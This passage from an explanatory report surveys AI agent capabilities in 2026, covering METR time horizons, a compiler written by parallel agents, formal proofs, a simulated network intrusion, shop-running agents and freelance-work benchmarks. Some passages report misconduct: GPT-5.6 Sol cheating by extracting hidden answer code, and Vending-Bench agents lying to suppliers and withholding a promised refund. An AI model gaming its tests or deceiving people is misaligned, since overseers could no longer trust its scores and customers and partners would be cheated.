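A 50% success rate may be enough when a company can quickly reject bad attempts and run the agent again, but not when the agent runs payroll. According to the note by METR's co-author, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly tasks where errors are costly and hard to detect.

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. In the formula, an 80% chance of success requires (t/h)^b = 1/4, so a fivefold gap gives b ≈ 0.86. A 99% chance requires (t/h)^b = 1/99. With the same b, the 99% horizon is 27 hours divided by 207, or about eight minutes.

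The eight-minute estimate could easily be wrong, because a moderate change in the 80% horizon changes the 99% horizon about fourfold. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would be 6.75 hours, and the 99% horizon would be 16 minutes. If it were a sixth, the figures would be 4.5 hours and 4 minutes.

Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results from the longest tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and its top and bottom can't move independently. If a model improves only on the longest tasks, its curve gets flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon although it does no worse on shorter tasks.

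METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. The co-author estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of the 300. With only 20 tasks, it would usually fail none and look the same as a perfect agent. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were impossible because of grading mistakes, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

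### Why do longer tasks fail more often?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks partly because mistakes accumulate, as they do in long physics derivations. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and one wrong step ruins the result, an agent will finish 74% of 30-step tasks, about the average length in the original OSWorld (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). At 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average in OSWorld 2.0, it will finish only 4% (0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04). To finish half of these longer tasks, it would have to get 99.8% of its steps right. In this simple model, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate.

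The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's results in 2025. Ord's model measures a task in human time instead of steps, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the half-life is 27 hours, the agent completes 50% of 27-hour tasks, 25% of 54-hour tasks and 12.5% of 81-hour tasks. The next table compares the half-life model with the logistic curve, assuming the fivefold gap from 2025. Both give 50% success at 27 hours but differ for shorter and longer tasks.

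| | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Success on a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 17% |

The disagreement is largest for long tasks. An agent that finishes one in six month-long projects could be worth running several times if the projects are easy to check, but an agent that finishes one in 70 probably isn't. Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly a fifth, so actual success rates declined more gradually than the model predicts.

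The model can fail, for example, when an agent recovers from its errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the agent completes a 318-step task 73% of the time instead of 4%. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

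Agents can handle much longer tasks in software than in office programs, probably partly because an error message or a failed test often reveals a programming mistake in time for the agent to fix it. An agent that enters the wrong location in an expense claim gets no such warning.

Whether an agent fails depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included the model's 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded in all of six runs on only one task in 64. An employer whose agent has repeatedly done a certain kind of task well can therefore expect better results on it than the horizon suggests.

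Task length sometimes doesn't predict difficulty. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, which consists of paid freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. Expensive jobs should usually take more hours, so METR's method would predict more failures on them. A METR co-author mentions this result and has no explanation for it.

### From one hour to 27

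In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates in January 2026 using 228 tasks. The table shows results from that update and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The January figures predate a small correction to METR's calculations.

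| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

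The increase from minutes to hours is far too large to be a measurement error, but the ranking of models with similar estimates is much less certain. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% from 2.3 hours in the first version, mainly because METR changed the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These revisions made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024.

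By early 2026, few of the test tasks were still hard for the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

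Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting runs with cheating as failures, as METR normally does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (nearly six years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a reliable measure of the model's ability.

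The November report used new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two rates may differ because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. Neither rate indicates a further acceleration, because METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was already faster, at one doubling every 89 days, or 2.9 months.

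*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) and some other news reports describe the new result as a working week, but 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days.

Faisal says that most of the human times behind the new figure are estimates. The January version already had this weakness, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Measuring the others would be expensive. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if everyone succeeded.

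If the estimates of human task times are all too high by the same factor, every horizon is too long, but the doubling time doesn't change. It would change if the estimates were accurate for short tasks but not for long ones. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, while plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't rule out the possibility that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

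Cotra's forecasts show how uncertain the measurements had become. In January, Cotra predicted that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, then raised that to more than 100 hours after seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the first forecast, although the new tasks may not be comparable with those Cotra had in mind.

### When would the horizon reach a month?

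A full-time worker works about 167 hours a month. For the task length to grow from 27 hours to 167, it must double about 2.6 times (log₂(167/27)). That takes about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, until around September 2027, or about 18 months at seven months per doubling, until around June 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a date between late 2028 and early 2031, so even the slower pace now gives an earlier date than that range.

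The faster forecast assumes that whatever has driven recent progress will keep working. A common explanation for that progress is that AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. If much of the gain came from moving a larger share of computing to this training, progress could slow once that share can't grow much further. The slower forecast assumes that the recent speed-up was temporary and that progress will return to its average pace from 2019 to 2025. It leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research and shorten the doubling time again.

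Both calculations also assume a starting point of 27 hours. If that is off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% moves the date further. If the fivefold gap between the two horizons persists, the 80% horizon will reach a month only when the 50% horizon reaches 835 hours, which would take about 18 months at the fast pace and 35 at the slow one.

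Horizons might also stop growing exponentially. When METR compared several shapes for the trend in 2025, an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise ever more steeply until it became infinite. But a curve that levels off looks almost exactly like an exponential at first, so the good fit can't rule out a later slowdown. Some argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because a system that could do everything a person can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. METR's co-author calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how quickly growth would depart from the exponential, and some forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on what they assume about this.

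It is not clear what counts as a month-long task. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the ones before it. A month-long software project can usually be split into smaller pieces, so a team will finish it faster than one person. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might carry out projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others doing the pieces.

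Cotra doubts this will work completely. People on a project usually understand more of its purpose than anyone writes down, and dividing six months of work precisely enough that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. METR's tasks can't settle the question because, as its co-author notes, none involve repeated exchanges with a person. Someone who says an AI has a three-year horizon might mean that it can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none.

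### Does an eight-hour horizon automate an eight-hour job?

METR says it doesn't, for three reasons. One is that its human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who has maintained a program for years knows where the bugs tend to be and which shortcuts are safe. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the same ratio held for a 27-hour task, an experienced maintainer would finish it in 1.5 to 5.4 hours, and a company that used an agent instead would save only that much of the maintainer's time.

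METR's tasks also come from only a few fields. In follow-up work on other subjects, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. In a note, a co-author reports that horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on it. The co-author also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These comparisons are about a year old, and later results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that the gap for computer use has narrowed since.

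The remaining reason is that most jobs are messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations and conditions that change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

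If a program can grade a task, AI companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, and they do so on a large scale. METR's co-author argues that this makes it very hard to create automatically graded tasks that don't overstate how well models do on real work.

How much messiness matters for forecasts depends on whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is stable. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on their messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off. If real work is always ten times harder for a model than its length suggests, the same trend will arrive 3.3 doublings later, a delay of about 12 months at the fast pace and 23 at the slow one. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will grow too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is growing, citing the much shorter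 horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own internal work.

### Tests of judgement

For its November report, METR added tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff scored the designs. Designing such a test requires choosing an ability worth measuring, inventing tasks that measure it, and foreseeing how a model might get a high score without having the ability.

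Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being worth using. For instance, a proposal might be clear and workable but measure something METR already measures better.

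In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably resembles a test that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, which used conceptual arguments that people had rated. An argument can't be tested by running it, as a program can. Experts also disagree about which arguments are good, so a model's score depends partly on whose ratings count as correct.

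In the same report, Kinniment and colleagues found very different results for checkable work, with models usually matching or beating the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Training may explain much of the contrast. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can immediately check whether the model succeeded, and nobody can write such a program for the quality of a research idea.

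In June, METR saw a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model had solved some software tasks that no earlier public model could, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced AI research projects lasting several weeks. The agents whose papers were rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made comparable mistakes, such as abandoning promising ideas after tests that were too small.

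Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, but nobody has measured a doubling time for tasks that require judgement. It is hard to measure because there are few such tasks, people have to grade each attempt, and their standards may change from one year to the next. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

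## What have agents produced in their longest runs?

In runs lasting from hours to weeks, agents have written a compiler, rebuilt existing programs, proved that parts of 123 software libraries can't crash, and broken into a well-defended test network. Some of this work would have taken people weeks or months, far longer than METR's 27-hour horizon. In each case the goal was precise, and the agents could quickly tell whether an attempt had worked. Agents that ran small shops had to wait longer to learn whether a decision was good, and they did much worse.

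### A compiler written by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch in early 2026. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted this one to compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system, which is written mostly in the language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

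With no agent in charge, each one picked a task, claimed it by writing a small text file, and merged its changes into the shared code when it finished. A simple loop then started a new session. Because a new session had no memory of earlier ones, the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

Carlini spent most of the effort on tests that showed the agents what to fix. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. But the kernel is one huge program, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files that the new compiler had compiled, and further rounds could narrow it down.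 The agents could then work on different bugs, but only because a person had noticed the problem and reorganised the work.

The finished compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites and can build a version of Linux for three kinds of processor. On ordinary PCs it relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux, because the code it produces for that stage takes up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it builds run less efficiently than those GCC builds with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

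*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers and programming languages, was generally impressed, but concluded that AI automates writing code, which makes designing software and maintaining it over the long term more important.

The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time or earlier attempts at the project. Claude Opus 4.5 had earlier written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The agents had no internet access, but GCC's source code is public, so Claude had probably seen much of it in training.

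### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents try to rebuild 25 existing programs. An agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the code or go online. Its copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent, so a copy that only stores the expected answers will fail.

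One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours, so the time saved is known only roughly. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. A solution must pass every test, so these copies count as failures, although most gotree users would never notice the difference.

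Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, the highest of the models tested when the benchmark came out, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar. The 19-day run in The Decoder's headline cost $2,600, and nobody intervened in it. Epoch AI's current leaderboard stops each attempt after seven days and leaves out the smallest programs, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

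All but three of the programs are in the public release, and the models have probably seen the original code of many of them. Epoch AI checked for signs that the models had memorised the code. Agents rebuilt several programs for which there were no such signs and failed on some for which there were, so memorisation may have helped but is probably not the main reason for their successes.

METR's 27-hour time horizon summarises results on many kinds of software task, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the MirrorCode result on a task of at least two weeks. MirrorCode's tasks have an unusual advantage because the original program is a complete description of what the copy should do. An agent can run the original to find out in a second how a command should handle an empty file, whereas a programmer building something new has to ask the client, who may not have thought about it.

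### What do the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee?

Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share, for example to read images or compressed files. Such proofs used to take experts years.

Programmers usually look for crashes by fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds a library many random or slightly altered inputs. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of just 100 bytes.

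The proofs cover 239 of these small test programs, about two per library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that each test program will exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, failing one of its own built-in checks or making a memory error, such as reading past the end of the stored data. Attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer.

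People had already written the fuzzing tests, which software turned into formal statements for Claude to prove. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. A test program with 18,000 processor instructions needs about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. It couldn't prove that a program never crashes until the bugs that crashed it were fixed, so for those programs the guarantee covers only the repaired version.

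The guarantee doesn't cover whether a library does its job correctly. If an image library turned every photo upside down but never crashed, the proof would still hold. The guarantee also excludes parts of a library that the test programs never use. The proofs are for code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and PCs use other kinds. They also assume that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post by a company that sells software verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that any proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

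In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved stronger properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that outsiders can't read the messages exchanged when two people first connect. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents found the proofs on their own. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to read only those 26,000 lines, because a computer can check the rest. For November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read only a few lines.

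Claude worked for 11 days, largely without help, to produce the machine-checked proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Proof checkers suit long runs because they reject a bad step immediately, however long the agent has been working.

### Breaking into a hardened network

On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the models started with a goal and administrative control of the company's research systems, and worked without human help. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm and, unlike in its earlier networks, did not plant a weakness for models to find.

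Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

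Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that automatic protection was running but no security team was watching or responding. A real team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity and shut it out. An error in the setup also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network was small, with no real users and no old, forgotten systems, which may have made it easier to explore but also removed weaknesses that attackers often find in real companies.

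### Once, or every time?

A single successful run shows that a model can complete a task, but not how often it will. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's easier networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI reported that a newer version later completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network that no model had completed before in 3 of 10.

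GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs were on the same network, with the same setup error, so they show only that the model can reliably break into that network. It might fail every time on a different one. To estimate how widely an ability applies, testers need many different tasks, as in MirrorCode.

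The compiler is one project with one successful run, so we don't know how often another run would produce a compiler that can build Linux. If one run in five worked, each success would cost $100,000 on average, and someone would also have to test the compilers to find the one that works.

### Running a shop

A programming agent can see from a failed test within minutes that something is wrong, but a shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock may not find out for weeks, and even then may not know whether the problem was the product, the price or the weather.

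Vending-Bench, created by the start-up Andon Labs in 2025, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Agents in failed runs often believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't. They rarely recovered from the resulting confusion, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

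A second version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, the best result at the time, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The agent made some of this money by lying to suppliers to get lower prices and by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it. The score counts only the final bank balance, so it doesn't penalize this conduct.

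In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people stocked the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude didn't take the offer. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

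Newer models did better in a second phase later that year, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to better tools and a rule requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Checking first helps the agent avoid sales that would lose money, much as automatic tests help programmers catch bugs before code goes into use.

But an agent running a shop has to deal with customers, who can try to talk it into bad decisions. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a Claude-run vending machine in their newsroom in late 2025, they persuaded Claude to give away its stock. Claude also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. All of these shop results are at least ten months old, so they are weak evidence of how the models of December 2026 would do.

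## Does agents' work meet the standard of paid professionals?

Agents' work sometimes meets a professional standard, but how often depends on the kind of work and the test. In February 2026, experts judged the best model's office documents to be at least as good as a professional's in 74% of cases. At that time, the best agent reached the same level on about 4% of freelance projects, many of them in design, video and sound. By November, that share had risen to 41%. Yet that month, none of six models, including the two strongest, did Epoch AI's own work as well as the organization expects its employees to.

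A computer can check whether a compiler builds Linux, but a price quote or an advertisement has to satisfy the person who pays for it. The tests behind these figures, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the Epoch Automation Reports, each apply that person's standard in a different way.

### Office assignments in blind comparison

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of work done on computers. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments based on their own work. There are 30 assignments for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

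*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a few of the public assignments. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a single report on an insurance claim. Experts took about seven hours per assignment on average.

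Other experts then compare the AI's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and can call a tie. When GDPval came out in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro is now several generations old, so current models would probably score higher.

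A model exactly as good as the professional would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count for both sides. If the two tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro, which did tie 14% of the time, was well above that level, with 60% wins and 26% losses. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had nearly the same win-or-tie rate, 71%, but it won only 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%.

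The judges' choices don't show how bad the losing work was. A model may lose because its spreadsheet looks slightly clumsy or because it quoted a price below cost. An employer could tolerate many clumsy spreadsheets, but a few quotes below cost could lose more money than the model saves. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how OpenAI got the experts to judge the work as paying customers would, rather than by its appearance.

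### What the assignments leave out

Winning a comparison in GDPval also doesn't show that an agent can do the whole job, because the test ends when the agent hands in its first version. In the medical equipment assignment, someone has already decided that the client needs a quote and has attached the right price list. A real account manager might have to find out that the client still owes money for last year's order, or remember that a colleague promised a discount over lunch. The client may reply that the price is too high or that the hospital wants a different machine. The manager then has to revise the quote, perhaps several times, while keeping the sale profitable.

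The assignments supply almost everything the agent needs that it can't find online. Brand and Burnham point out that they come without a company's usual clutter of files and policies, and that removing private information may have simplified the data. They also note that about 5% of the assignments are now easier with hindsight. In one, the agent must analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but it can now look up what happened.

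GDPval is better evidence that AI can help professionals with parts of their work. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse whether an expert supervising a model could do the assignments faster and more cheaply than an expert working without AI. The supervising expert can supply the missing facts and deal with the client.

### Projects that clients had already paid for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) contains 240 past projects that clients paid freelancers to do through Upwork, a website for hiring people for individual jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and elsewhere, introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The projects cover 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's overview page, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000.

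The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers. According to Brand and Burnham, each had earned at least $23,000 on Upwork, and they received an average of $41 for handing over an old piece of work. The freelancers reported that a project took 29 hours on average. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a median of 11.5 hours, so a minority of very long projects pulls up the average. Clients paid about $600 per project, or roughly $21 an hour.

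One public project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features, based on photographs from different angles. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a specific list of instruments. The selection leans heavily towards such work because Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that a judge can assess by looking or listening. Much remote work, such as managing people or answering customers over several weeks, doesn't fit this format.

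An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Judges then decide whether a reasonable client would consider the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. This test is fairly strict, because a real client might accept slightly worse work, especially at a lower price.

### Why the judges rejected most of the work

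At launch, the best agent, Manus, passed only 2.5% of the projects. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article about Epoch AI's test posted a breakdown of the early failures, in which 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Someone who doesn't know the trade can easily spot an incomplete project but may miss poor quality.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, shows how newer agents went wrong. In one project, a client had an engagement ring with a rectangular stone and wanted to see it with a pointed oval one, in rose gold and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models did, but on closer inspection the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude, rounded shape that a professional wouldn't deliver.

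Another client wanted a floor plan with measurements, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of its own 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed a problem until a builder needed the dimensions.

The fake picture also helps explain why the Center for AI Safety still relies on human judges. The center built an AI judge that opens and inspects both versions of a project, and set its threshold so that it passed about 3% of four older models' work, as people had. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, so it can still help track relative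 progress.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge fails for the same reason as the AI workers. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the project in 3D software and examine the geometry, and agents are still poor at operating such software. GDPval's automatic grader did better, agreeing with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

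### From 2.5% to 41%

The best automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. The November figures come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes them from the comparisons Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Agent or model | Results from | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
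| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

A rate of 41.3% means that 99 of the 240 projects passed. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance in the choice of projects can't explain Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the others or the rise since July, when 38 of Claude Fable 5's projects passed.

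Better harnesses explain part of the increase since launch. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project, on computers without much of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

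More time and software were not enough by themselves, though. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more programs but scored only about 4%. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the critic, and Fable 5's rate was almost twice Opus 4.8's. But Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

With a budget of $150 per attempt and a pass rate of 15.8%, each accepted project would cost up to $950, more than the $600 that clients paid on average. The true cost was lower, because many attempts didn't use the whole budget. But someone would also have to review about six deliveries to find each good one, or between two and three at a pass rate of 41.3%.

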